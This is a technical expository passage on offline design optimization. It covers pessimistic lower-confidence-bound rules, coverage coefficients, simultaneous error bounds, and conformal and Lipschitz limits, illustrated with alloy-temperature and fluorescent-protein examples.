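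Jiang and Xie describe a further refinement for a comparator distribution q. If only the average quality under q matters, errors at different designs can cancel, and in the linear case the coefficient depends only on the average feature vector. In the alloy example, a comparator that picks 300 °C or 700 °C with equal probability has a coefficient of 1, the same as 500 °C, although 300 °C and 700 °C each have a coefficient of 101 on their own.

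### Covering every candidate or only the comparator

All-policy coverage requires a small coefficient C for every candidate the optimizer might choose, while single-policy coverage requires it only for the comparator. The greedy bound contains the chosen design's width, so it requires all-policy coverage, but the pessimistic bound requires only single-policy coverage. In Jiang and Xie's general theorems, the two regret bounds have almost the same form, except that the greedy one contains the largest C over all policies and the pessimistic one contains C at the comparator.

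The difference can be enormous. The probabilities μ(x) add up to one, so among k candidates at least one has a density coefficient of k or more, however the laboratory collects its data. Among GFP variants with ten mutations, at least one therefore has a coefficient of 2 × 10²⁴ or more. With d features, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that an experimenter can choose measurements so that no candidate's coefficient exceeds d, but an offline designer can't choose the measurements.

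*Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) describes coverage of one optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption for learning the optimal value accurately. Its strongest assumption is that every action has positive probability in every state.

The same contrast appears in recent work on reward models, which predict how good a language model's response to a prompt is. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare two ways of training them. To turn prediction error into regret, they let γ² bound the average squared error over the recorded responses, after subtracting each prompt's average error, which does not affect the ranking. With a single prompt, a response x then has an error of at most γ√(C(x) − 1), where C(x) = 1/μ(x). The regret is at most

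2γ√(C_all − 1) for the greedy choice, and 2γ√(C* − 1) for the pessimistic choice,

where C* is the coefficient of the best response and C_all is the largest coefficient of any response that some function in the model class ranks first. If the best response makes up a tenth of the data and the rarest of these candidates one in 10,000, the bounds are 6γ and about 200γ.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this improvement comes with a practical difficulty. Unlike the greedy rule, which needs only the predictions, the pessimistic rule subtracts γ√(C(x) − 1), so the designer must also know the data distribution and a bound on the error. That bound depends on how well the model class can fit the truth, and a worst-case value may be too crude to be useful.

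A single-policy guarantee can also depend partly on how well the data cover every other policy. Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, study a rule that estimates each policy's loss by reweighting and adds a penalty proportional to the policy's average value of 1/μ. The main term in their bound depends on the comparator's coverage, but a smaller term, which shrinks like 1/N rather than 1/√N, depends on the largest density ratio of any policy. In simulations based on four classification datasets, the penalty gave a median improvement of 11.7% over the same methods without it, and it helped most when there were few data relative to the number of actions.

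### The best option's coefficient

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) based a theory of offline learning on the coefficient of the best option, C* = 1/μ(x*), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*. The coefficient is 1 when all the data come from the best option, as when an expert supplied them, and large when the best option is rare in the data.

For bandits with payoffs between 0 and 1, the LCB rule provably has an average regret of at most order √(C*/N), ignoring logarithmic factors, once N is somewhat larger than C*. Using the rule does not require knowing C*. The same bound holds for regret measured against any other option, with that option's coefficient in place of C*. The greedy rule has no such guarantee. For every N of at least 500, there is a problem in which the best option supplies more than 90% of the data but the greedy rule's average regret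 is still close to 0.3.

When C* is at least 2, no rule can improve on √(C*/N) in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. Another option may then have been measured as often as the best one, so a rule cannot identify the best option from the counts and has to rely on noisy payoffs.

When C* is below 2, the best option supplies more than half of the data on average, and a designer who knows this can ignore the payoffs and pick the option with the most measurements. This fails only if the best option gets no more than half of the measurements, which becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows. If C* is 1.5, the average regret is at most 0.003 with 100 measurements and less than 0.00001 with 200. For comparison, √(C*/N) is 0.12 and 0.09, respectively. When C* exceeds 2, picking the most-measured option can fail completely.

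The LCB rule cannot be optimal both below and above C* = 2. Widening all the intervals by a large factor makes it pick the most-measured option, and shrinking them towards zero makes it greedy. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that any factor large enough to achieve the exponential rate at C* = 1.5 gives a worse rate than √(C*/N) at C* = 6. The conflict disappears in problems with at least two contexts (for example, two types of patient who may need different treatments), but choosing a single design is not such a problem.

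The coefficient is rarely below 2 in design datasets, since a designer is usually looking for something better than the design that dominates the records. In the GFP data, the unmutated protein accounts for less than 5% of the readings, so its coefficient is at least 22. A variant with a single reading has a coefficient equal to the total number of readings, which is more than 54,000. Then √(C/N) is 1, the entire range of payoffs in this theory, so the bound is useless.

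### A single point in a continuous space

Many designs have continuous settings, such as a temperature or a thickness. If the data come from a smooth distribution, the probability of measuring any exact setting is zero, so any single design has an infinite density ratio. Reweighting also fails, because its variance can be infinite.

One remedy is to compare with a small range of designs instead of a single design. Wang and colleagues consider one setting between 0 and 1 and replace each choice with a random draw from a window of width H around it. If N measurements are spread evenly, the density ratio is about 1/H and the effective number of measurements is NH. With 10,000 measurements and a window of 0.1, that is 1,000. But with ten settings, a window of 0.1 in each would cover only one part in 10¹⁰ of the space and would almost certainly contain no measurements.

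The comparator is now also weaker, because its quality is an average over the window, and a narrow peak may barely raise that average. *Contextual Bandits with Smooth Regret* (2022) makes a similar point about large finite sets of actions. If quality is linear in the features and the best action lies in a direction that no other action shares, the best smoothed distribution can be arbitrarily worse than that action.

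The other remedy is to use features or a restricted class of functions, as in the alloy example, where every exact temperature has a finite coefficient. This keeps the single design as the comparator but requires an assumption about f. Smoothing requires no such assumption, but it guarantees only the average quality of a window.

### Every design measured once

Suppose the dataset contains one measurement of each of 10,000 designs, all with the same noise. Without a shared model, the widths are equal, so the pessimistic rule ranks the designs in the same order as the greedy rule. The standard formula √(2 log(k/δ)), with k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, gives a width of about 4.9 noise standard deviations for all the lower bounds to hold together with 95% probability. (If the errors are exactly normal and independent, 4.4 is enough.) If every design has a true quality of zero, the highest reading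 will be around 3.9 standard deviations, and its lower bound will be about −1.

The GFP data are close to this case, since the median variant has a single replicate. With 51,715 variants, the formula gives a width of 5.3 standard deviations. If each variant had one reading, with the same noise as readings of the unmutated protein, twice the width would be about 1.05 on the base-10 log scale. The chosen protein would then be guaranteed only to be at least about one eleventh as bright as the brightest in the dataset.

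*Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (Zhang, Zhai and Zanette, 2024) shows that one measurement per option can still support a useful guarantee if the choice can be a mixture of options. In the paper's example, half of 10,000 options are good, with payoffs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the other half are bad, with normal payoffs of mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Only a bad option can produce a reading above 1.5, and about seven of them will. Both the greedy rule and the LCB rule pick the option with the highest reading, which is almost certainly a bad one with an average payoff of 0.

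Choosing an option uniformly at random gives an average payoff of 0.5. The data determine this value precisely because it is an average over 10,000 readings. A simple calculation gives a lower bound of 0.488 that holds with 90% probability. The dataset covers the uniform mixture very well, with a density ratio of 1, although each option on its own has a ratio of 10,000.

The TRUST algorithm starts from the uniform mixture and shifts probability towards options with high readings. It considers only mixtures whose estimated improvement over the starting point has a standard error of at most ε, because an unrestricted search would simply put all the probability on the option with the highest reading. For each ε, it finds the largest estimated improvement, uses simulation to calculate the largest improvement that noise alone could plausibly produce within the same limit, and subtracts the second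 from the first. It then uses the ε with the largest difference.

This applies the LCB rule to improvements in mixtures instead of to single options, and the proof has the same structure. The shortfall against any comparator mixture is at most twice the noise allowance for that mixture's ε. In the example, TRUST's mixture has an average payoff of 0.92, with a guaranteed value of about 0.6. The ε TRUST selects implies a mixture spread over the equivalent of roughly 4,000 options and a mean squared density ratio of about 2.4.

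The example suits the method because half the options are good. In a second test, with 1,000 options whose average payoffs rise evenly from 0 to 1, TRUST and LCB had almost the same average payoff over eight runs (0.725 and 0.718). But TRUST was more reliable. Its worst run scored 0.658, against 0.239 for LCB, and its average guaranteed value was 0.544, against 0.156.

For a designer who can make many different proteins, the average over a mixture may be the right measure of success. A designer who can make only one has to draw it at random from the mixture. In the first example that gives a good option 92% of the time, but the guarantee applies only to the average over draws, not to the design drawn. A designer also can't use a mixture to find a rare exception. If one of the 10,000 options had a quality of 1 and the rest had 0, with the same noise of 0.5, more than 200 of the others would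 probably have higher readings than the good one.

### The best well-covered design

A short way to state the pessimistic guarantee is that the rule does nearly as well as the best well-covered data point. Precisely, when the intervals hold,

f(p) ≥ max over x of [f(x) − 2b(x)].

The benchmark is the design with the highest value of true quality minus twice the width. Suppose three designs have true qualities of 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0 and widths of 0.05, 0.1 and 1.0. Their values are 0.9, 1.1 and 0, so the guarantee is a quality of at least 1.1. The benchmark is the second design, even though the third has higher quality and the first is better covered.

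For any width w, the pessimistic choice is at most 2w worse than the best design whose width is w or less, so no cutoff separates well-covered designs from the rest.

"Best" refers to true quality, which the designer does not know, rather than the highest measurement in the dataset. "Data point" is also too narrow, because a design with one noisy measurement may be poorly covered and an untested design may be well covered. In the alloy example, if nobody has tried 520 °C, it is still well covered, with a coefficient of 2, when strength is a straight-line function of temperature. The coefficient is infinite if the metallurgist assumes nothing about how strength varies. Coverage therefore depends on the assumed model as well as the measurements, and if strength actually peaks at 510 °C and then falls, the width calculated from the straight line may be too small.

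## Lower bounds that hold at every design

The straight line gives the metallurgist a finite width at every temperature, but the pessimistic guarantee also requires those widths to be correct at every temperature the rule might choose. Statisticians call bounds that hold at every candidate at once simultaneous or uniform, as opposed to pointwise bounds, which hold with the stated probability at any one design fixed in advance.

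Suppose an optimizer compares a million designs that all have true quality zero, and the predictions have independent normal errors with standard deviation one. A pointwise 95% interval extends 1.96 either side of the prediction, so about 25,000 of the lower bounds will be above zero. The highest prediction will be about 4.9, so the highest lower bound will be about 2.9. The interval for the design with the highest lower bound will miss its true quality in practically every dataset, even though the interval for any design chosen in advance has a 95% chance of containing it.

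### Finite lists

The simplest remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of k intervals fails with probability at most δ/k, all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the errors are correlated. For independent measurements between 0 and 1, Jiang and Xie start from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its mean. Combined with the union bound, it gives the earlier bandit width for payoffs in this range,

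b(x) = √(log(2k/δ) / (2n(x))),

where n(x) is the number of measurements of x. For a width of 0.1 with δ = 0.05, a single design fixed in advance needs 185 measurements, while each design in a list of a million needs 876.

The number of candidates therefore matters less than one might expect. If the errors are normal with known standard errors, these widths make all the intervals hold together with 95% probability:

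| Number of designs | Width in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1 million | 5.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 10.6 |

The width less than doubles when the number of designs increases from a million to 10²⁴. The difficulty is finding a correct standard error for an unmeasured design.

Hoeffding's formula also assumes that the number of measurements of each design does not depend on the readings. Laboratories often break this assumption by measuring promising designs again. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011) give a width that holds for every number of measurements at once in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, so the laboratory can decide as it goes which designs to repeat. With 100 designs, 100 measurements of each and noise with standard deviation one, their width is 0.46, compared with 0.41 when those numbers are fixed in advance.

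### Linear models

A union bound can't cover an infinite list, such as every temperature in a range, but a linear model can. Assume that f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw for known features φ(x) and an unknown weight vector w of length at most S, and that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Ridge regression estimates w by minimizing the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights. Let V = λI + NΣ, where Σ is the same d-by-d matrix as in the feature measure of coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following width is valid for every design:

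b(x) = β √(φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x)), with β = R√(2 log(√det(V) / (λ^(d/2) δ))) + S√λ.

The width is often called elliptical because the weights that remain plausible after seeing the data form an ellipsoid around the estimate.

The prediction error at x equals φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹(Z − λw), where Z is the sum of the measured feature vectors, each multiplied by the noise in its measurement. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most √(φ(x)ᵀV⁻¹φ(x)) times a number that depends on the noise but not on x. A single probability bound on that number therefore bounds the error at every design, even when there are infinitely many.

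The bound on Z comes from an inequality of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, and *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a compact version of the proof. For any fixed vector ν, exp(νᵀZ/R − ½νᵀ(V − λI)ν) has expected value at most one. Averaging it over normally distributed ν gives an expression in ZᵀV⁻¹Z whose expected value is still at most one. Markov's inequality then implies that large values of ZᵀV⁻¹Z are unlikely.

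The margin needed to cover every design at once grows with the number of features. If the metallurgist fixed the temperatures in advance and the noise is exactly normal with known variance, ordinary least squares requires a margin of 2.45 standard errors to cover every temperature, compared with 1.96 for one temperature. With 1,000 features, the margin would be about 33 standard errors. For a list of a million candidates, the union bound requires only 5.5 standard errors however many features there are, so it is the better choice for a designer with many features and a finite list.

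In practice, people often replace β with a tuned constant. In *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zhou, Qi and colleagues (2023) varied the constant in Jin and colleagues' linear width from 0 to 10 in a simulated treatment problem and found that the regret was highly sensitive to it. They propose computing a region that contains the model's parameters with 95% posterior probability, and using the lowest prediction for x within that region. These lower bounds hold simultaneously because they all come from the same region. However, the proof is asymptotic and assumes that the model is correct. The algorithm also searches the region by random sampling, which can miss the lowest prediction when there are many parameters.

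### Kernels and Gaussian processes

Gaussian-process regression replaces the list of features with a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how closely the qualities of two designs are related. It produces a posterior mean m(x) and a posterior standard deviation σ(x), which is small near measured designs and grows with distance from them. The lower confidence bound is m(x) − βσ(x).

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, prove that this bound holds for all designs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

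β = B + R√(log det(K + λ̄I) + 2 log(1/δ)).

K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured designs, and λ̄ is the larger of 1 and the noise variance used in the regression. B is an assumed upper limit on the norm of f, which measures how large and rough f is relative to the kernel. If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump with the kernel's shape and height h has norm h, while a function with much narrower bumps has a large or infinite norm. With δ = 0.05 and λ̄ = 1, 100 measurements of the same design give β = B + 3.3R, and 100 measurements of unrelated designs give β = B + 8.7R.

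The data cannot establish B, because adding a narrow bump between the measured designs raises the norm without changing f at any of them. Fiedler and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge but leave a general method to future work. They also explain that earlier bounds of this kind were so wide that engineers usually replaced β with an ad hoc constant, which loses the guarantee. In *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes*, Guo (2026) also uses a score of the form m(x) − ασ(x) but calls it a decision rule, which is a valid lower bound only under further statistical assumptions.

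Another approach avoids the norm by assuming that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) applies a union bound to a grid of G points, which gives β = √(2 log(G/δ)), and adds a term for how much the functions can change between grid points. With ten settings and 100 values of each, G is 10²⁰ and β is 9.9. *Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Optimization* (2020) gives a bound that needs no grid, but its multiplier grows as the data reduce σ(x). The extra factor is about 2.4 where σ(x) is 1% of its value before any measurements.

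In these results, the probability is over both the draw of f and the noise. A 95% bound can therefore fail far more than 5% of the time for a particular f that would be unusual under the assumed process. Fiedler and colleagues treat f as fixed, so their probability is over the noise only.

All these bounds also assume that the kernel is known, but users normally fit its length-scale (the distance over which quality changes appreciably) to the same data. Fiedler and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply in that case. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) gives a Bayesian method that finds a range that probably contains the true length-scale, then widens the interval enough to hold for every value in that range. According to the paper, this method has no evident equivalent for bounds based on a norm.

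### Neural networks

Linear and kernel bounds work because they assume something about f that limits how much f can differ from the surrogate away from the data. Assuming that some neural network represents f gives no such limit if the class of networks is large, because for almost any unmeasured design the class contains networks that fit the data equally well but give very different predictions. Training selects one of these networks, but there is no known general method for using that selection to compute a width that is valid for the true f. Very wide networks can behave like kernel methods, and the kernel bounds then apply if f satisfies their norm assumption.

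Designers therefore use heuristics. One is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting values and use the spread of their predictions as the interval width. If all the networks make the same mistake, the spread does not reveal it. Another heuristic treats the values in a network's last hidden layer as the features φ(x) and applies the ridge formula. However, the network learned those features from the same data, and f may not be linear in them. If the network maps an unfamiliar design to nearly the same features as a familiar one, the unfamiliar design also gets a narrow interval.

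Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured how often 95% intervals contain the true value away from the training data. They compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. In five of these, the test data lay entirely beyond the training range, such as concrete older than any in the training set. In the other two, the test data came from a new type of engine fault and an air sensor's first winter. The table gives averages over the seven datasets for some of the methods.

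| Method | Coverage on similar data | Coverage on shifted data | Average width on shifted data, as a share of the target's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Random forest quantiles | 93% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution | 88% | 40% | 0.15 |

The Gaussian process did best mainly because its intervals were wide, and the result depended heavily on the kernel. On a ship-turbine dataset, the default kernel covered every shifted test point, with intervals twice as wide as the target's entire range. Kernels selected by validation on the training data covered 80% of the points. On a building-energy dataset, selecting the kernel the same way raised coverage from 8% to 48%. Across the benchmark, improvements on validation data from the training range did not predict improvements on the shifted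 data.

The ensemble's widths were too small, but they tended to be larger where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. This is encouraging for pessimistic methods, which depend on identifying the worst predictions. Results on protein data are less encouraging. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) tested seven methods on eight tasks. Ensembles were often among the most accurate of the neural methods but also among the worst calibrated, and a last-layer method often had narrow intervals with low coverage. On the tasks furthest from the training data, most methods' widths had almost no correlation with their errors.

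If intervals are too narrow but correctly ranked, multiplying their widths by a larger constant can fix them. *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* reports that ensembles detected unfamiliar molecules but at first underestimated the errors, and that recalibration largely corrected this. But an offline designer has no measurements from the new region for choosing the constant.

No optimizer chose the test points in these benchmarks. *A systematic analysis of regression models for protein engineering* points out that an unrestricted search can propose candidates unlike any test set. Coverage is likely to be worse than the averages above for candidates that an optimizer selects for their high lower bounds.

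### When some of the bounds are wrong

Suppose 100 of a million candidate designs have a lower bound of 2 but a true quality of 0. All the other bounds are valid, and the highest is 1. Then 99.99% of the lower bounds hold, but the pessimistic rule always picks one of the 100 designs whose bounds fail.

A wrong model can produce such errors systematically. Suppose the alloy's strength rises by two noise standard deviations for every 20 °C in the tested range, but falls above 540 °C, where the metallurgist has no measurements. A straight-line fit predicts a strength at 700 °C that is 20 noise standard deviations above that at 500 °C, while the simultaneous width at 700 °C is only about 2.5 in the same units. The lower bound keeps rising with temperature, so the pessimistic rule chooses the hottest setting the furnace allows. Under a straight-line model, this happens whenever the estimated slope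 is more than 2.45 standard errors above zero.

The guarantee weakens gradually if there is a limit on how wrong the intervals can be. Let f(x) lie between m(x) − b(x) − ε and m(x) + b(x) + ε at every candidate. Then for every comparator x,

f(p) ≥ L(p) − ε ≥ L(x) − ε ≥ f(x) − 2b(x) − 2ε.

One ε covers an overestimate at the chosen design, and the other covers an underestimate at the comparator. If the comparator's interval is valid, perhaps because that design has many measurements, the loss is only one ε. Adding ε to every width would give the same guarantee without changing the ranking, so a designer can choose without knowing ε and needs it only to determine how good the guarantee is.

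The largest violation matters, not the average. In the example with a million candidates, the largest violation, ε, is 2, while the average is 0.0002.

For linear models, ε can be calculated from the coverage coefficient C(x). If some linear function is within ε₀ of f at every design, least squares adds an error of at most ε₀(1 + √C(x)) to the error from noise. With ε₀ = 0.1, this bound is 0.2 at 500 °C and 1.1 at 700 °C. More measurements with the same spread of temperatures narrow the intervals but do not reduce the bound, so a slightly wrong model eventually produces narrow, invalid intervals. Restricting the search to designs with a coefficient of at most 10 keeps the added error below 0.42 but excludes all designs further from the data.

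### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates widths from n measured designs that played no part in training the surrogate, rather than from an assumption about the shape of f. Each of these designs has a score (m(xᵢ) − yᵢ)/σ(xᵢ), which is large when the surrogate overestimates. Here σ can be any positive measure of uncertainty, such as an ensemble's spread. The lower bound for a new design x is m(x) − qσ(x), where q is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score.

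If the new design comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any position among the n + 1 scores. Its measured value therefore falls below the bound with probability at most α, however bad the surrogate is. (With a constant σ, all the widths are equal, so pessimism changes nothing.)

Designs from an optimizer do not come from the training distribution. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues extended conformal prediction to designs whose distribution depends on the training data. They weight each score by the ratio of a design's probability under the design procedure to its probability under the training distribution. Because the design procedure depends on the data, they recompute the ratio for each training point after replacing that point with the new design and a hypothetical measurement of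 it.

One test used a complete set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, made from every combination of two parent proteins at 13 positions. For blue fluorescence, the 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time, as the theorem predicts. But when the design procedure strongly favored high predictions and had only 96 training measurements, many intervals covered the whole range of brightness in the data. For red fluorescence, favoring high predictions beyond a moderate level made the lower end of the interval less likely to exceed the brightness of one of the parents, even though the predictions themselves kept rising.

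### Certifying candidates from an optimizer

Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, uses weighted scores to decide which of an optimizer's proposals to accept. The method gives each proposal a lower bound and accepts it if the bound is at least a target τ. To find the weights, Choi models the optimizer as choosing a distribution Q that maximizes the average prediction minus T times the divergence of Q from the historical distribution P. The solution is

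Q(x) ∝ P(x) exp(m(x)/T),

so the weight w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is proportional to exp(m(x)/T). The surrogate thus supplies the weights, and the unknown constant of proportionality cancels.

For a proposal x, the method gives each held-out score a share of the total weight and assigns x's own share to a score of infinity, because x has not been measured. The multiplier q is the 1 − α quantile of these weighted scores. If x's share is more than α, q is infinite and the method cannot certify the proposal.

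Choi proves that a new measurement of a proposal drawn from Q is at least as high as its lower bound with probability at least 1 − α. The theorem assumes that:

- a given design has the same distribution of measurements in the historical data and in future tests;
- the held-out measurements play no part in training the surrogate, proposing designs or setting the weights;
- the true ratio Q(x)/P(x) is known and bounded, so Q cannot propose designs that P never produces.

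The guarantee is no longer exact when the weights are estimated. It also applies to the next measurement, which equals the true quality f(x) only if there is no noise.

Choi tested the method on a synthetic problem with a surrogate built to be overoptimistic, using 300 proposals in each of 40 runs. Only 41% of the proposals met the target, although the surrogate predicted that all would. Unweighted conformal bounds with a nominal level of 90% held 42% of the time, and 23% of the proposals they accepted were bad. The weighted bounds held 99% of the time. They certified 17% of the proposals, of which 0.4% were bad.

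These results have two qualifications. First, Choi gave the method the true value of T, because estimating it from validation data made most of the bounds useless. Second, the training designs lie between −1.5 and 1.5, while the proposals lie between 1.55 and 3.0. If the held-out designs come from the training range, as they do in the paper's general description, Q and P do not overlap and the theorem does not apply. The 99% is then an encouraging observation about one problem. Lawal and colleagues included a weighted conformal method in their benchmark, and on the five datasets that required extrapolation it gave no finite interval for 98% of the test points. On the concrete data it gave finite intervals for only 3% of the points, and only 67% of those intervals contained the true value.

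Although Choi's method computes a separate bound for each candidate, its guarantee holds only on average over proposals from Q and over held-out samples. The 90% level need not hold for a particular design, for all 300 proposals together, or for the proposals that pass the test. About 30 of the 300 bounds could fail, and the highest lower bound may well be one of them. The pessimistic theorem therefore does not follow from this guarantee.

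A union bound would make the conformal bounds simultaneous, but it would require many held-out measurements. Even with equal weights, a finite bound with failure probability α′ needs at least 1/α′ − 1 of them. For all 300 bounds to hold with 95% probability, that is 5,999 measurements, and for a million candidates it is about 20 million. If the errors were normal with known standard errors, the union bound would require only wider intervals, of 5.5 standard errors for the million candidates. The difference arises because conformal prediction requires no assumption about how large the rarest errors can be.

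Choi suggests combining the method with a procedure that limits the expected proportion of bad designs among those accepted, which suits a laboratory that will make many of the accepted designs. A designer who needs only one could draw a single proposal from Q before using the held-out measurements, then calculate its bound. If the assumptions hold, this gives a valid floor with probability 1 − α, averaged over the draw, but it doesn't limit how far the design falls short of a comparator. Drawing at random matters because an optimizer that always returns the same untested design puts all of Q's probability on a point with no held-out measurements, which makes the floor minus infinity.

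## Why the guarantee promises little improvement

Even when the bounds hold at every candidate, the pessimistic theorem rarely guarantees that the chosen design will be better than the best one in the dataset. Let r be the best measured design, and assume for now that measurements have no noise, so the designer knows f(r) and b(r) is zero. With r as the comparator, the theorem gives f(p) ≥ f(r), so the pessimistic choice p is at least as good as r. But the designer could get the same guarantee by choosing r itself. *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) makes this point about offline optimization in general. Because matching the best sample is trivial, the paper examines how close a method can come to the best design overall.

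The theorem does imply a gain if some other design x satisfies f(x) − 2b(x) > f(r), meaning that x beats r by more than twice the width b(x). But it gives no reason to think such a design exists. If one does, the designer will see it, because the lower bound at x is at least f(x) − 2b(x), which is above f(r).

Let r be the best measured design. The certified gain of a design x over r is the minimum of h(x) − h(r) over all functions h that could be the true objective f, given the data and the assumptions. Without noise, every such h has the same value at r, so the certified gain is the tightest valid lower bound at x, minus f(r). No measured design is better than r, so the gain can be positive only if x is unmeasured and its lower bound is above f(r). (With noise, the designer also has to allow for uncertainty about f(r), or bound the difference between the two designs directly.) Whether any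 unmeasured design meets this condition depends on the designer's assumptions about how quality varies between designs.

### No link between designs

Suppose the designer assumes only that quality lies between 0 and 1. At any unmeasured design x, objectives that agree with all the data can take any value in that range. The tightest lower bound at x is therefore 0, and the pessimistic rule returns r. Without those limits, two such objectives could differ at x by any amount.

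*Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) takes this case as its starting point and shows that a designer can do better when the objective is made up of parts that each depend on only a few variables.

Without such structure, no method can do better than pessimism in the worst case. Suppose a method picks an unmeasured design with probability q. If all the unmeasured designs have quality 0, the method's average quality is at most (1 − q)f(r), which is worse than returning r. The method can also only guess which unmeasured design is good. If one of k unmeasured designs has quality 1, the others have quality 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one, any method finds it with probability at most 1/k, which is practically zero for proteins because k is so large.

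### A limit on how fast quality changes

Similar designs usually have similar quality, and a simple way to express this is to assume that f changes by at most M per unit of distance between designs. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. If design xᵢ has an exact measurement yᵢ, then f(x) is at least yᵢ minus M times the distance from x to xᵢ. Every measurement gives a bound of this kind and all of them are valid, so the highest one is too:

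L(x) = max over i of [yᵢ − M · distance(x, xᵢ)].

No valid lower bound is higher than L, because L could be the true objective. L passes through every measurement, since the data satisfy the condition, and it never changes faster than M, since none of the functions inside the maximum does.

Each yᵢ is at most f(r), and each distance is at least the distance from x to the nearest measured design. So

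L(x) ≤ f(r) − M · (distance from x to the nearest measured design).

The lower bound L is highest at the best data point r, so the pessimistic rule returns r. No method, pessimistic or not, can guarantee an improvement over r, because f may equal L. In that case r is the best design anywhere, and any method that picks an unmeasured design loses at least M times that design's distance from the data.

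For example, suppose a metallurgist has exact strengths for an alloy heated to three temperatures: 240 megapascals (MPa) at 460 °C, 260 at 500 °C and 250 at 560 °C. Suppose also that strength changes by at most 1 MPa per degree. The same reasoning gives an upper bound, which is the smallest value over the data of yᵢ plus M times the distance to the i-th data point.

| Temperature | Lowest possible strength | Highest possible strength | Midpoint |
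|---|---|---|---|
| 460 °C (measured) | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 480 °C | 240 | 260 | 250 |
| 500 °C (measured) | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| 510 °C | 250 | 270 | 260 |
| 525 °C | 235 | 285 | 260 |
| 540 °C | 230 | 270 | 250 |
| 560 °C (measured) | 250 | 250 | 250 |

At 525 °C the alloy could be 25 MPa stronger or weaker than the best measured one. A smaller M narrows this range but doesn't move the peak of the lower bound. Even the smallest M that fits these data, 0.5, raises the lower bound at 525 °C only to 247.5 MPa, which is below the best measured strength of 260 MPa.

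*Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU* (Beliakov, 2026) uses the midpoint of the lower and upper bounds as a surrogate because it minimizes the largest possible error. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also derives this result. The midpoint never exceeds the highest measurement. If measurement i gives the lower bound at x, that bound is yᵢ minus a distance term, and the upper bound is at most yᵢ plus the same term, so the midpoint is at most yᵢ. Even a designer who simply maximized this surrogate would therefore have no reason to choose an unmeasured design.

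Beliakov also considers objectives that never decrease as some setting increases. Raising that setting above its value at r is then safe, but f may be flat from there on, so the certified gain is still zero. Noise doesn't increase the certified gain either. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) studies measurements whose errors have a known limit. Subtracting that limit from every yᵢ lowers L by the same amount everywhere, so L still peaks at the design with the highest reading, and L could still be the true objective.

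More data can, however, limit how much better the best design could be. If every design is within distance ρ of a measured one, r is at most Mρ worse than the best design of all. But this can take many measurements. Suppose each setting runs from 0 to 1 and the distance between two designs is the largest difference in any setting. Five measurements can put every design within 0.1 of a measured one when there is one setting, but ten settings require almost ten million.

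The problem remains hard even for an experimenter who can choose each measurement after seeing the last. *Optimization of Smooth Functions with Noisy Observations* (2018) shows that, without further assumptions, finding the best value of a smooth function from noisy measurements is as hard as reconstructing the whole function. With n measurements of a Lipschitz function of d settings, the worst-case error can't shrink faster than n^(−1/(2+d)). With ten settings, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many measurements.

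### A smooth Gaussian-process model

The Lipschitz condition allows f to turn sharply downwards right after a measured design, even if it was rising steadily up to that point. A smooth Gaussian process makes such turns unlikely, so an upward trend in the data is evidence about designs slightly beyond the measured ones.

Without noise, the posterior mean passes through the measurement at r and the posterior standard deviation σ(r) is zero, so the lower bound at r is f(r). Let x_t be the design at a small distance t from r in some fixed direction. Since f is smooth, f(x_t) is approximately f(r) plus t times the slope of f at r in that direction. Under the model the slope also has a normal distribution, and *Distribution of Gaussian Process Arc Lengths* (2017) explains how to obtain it from the kernel. Call its mean u and its standard deviation v. The designer knows f(r), so near r all the uncertainty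 comes from the slope:

m(x_t) ≈ f(r) + tu and σ(x_t) ≈ tv.

The lower confidence bound is then

m(x_t) − βσ(x_t) ≈ f(r) + t(u − βv).

The lower confidence bound rises away from r only if the estimated slope u exceeds β times its uncertainty v (u > βv). A smaller step does not help, because the expected gain and the uncertainty shrink in the same proportion.

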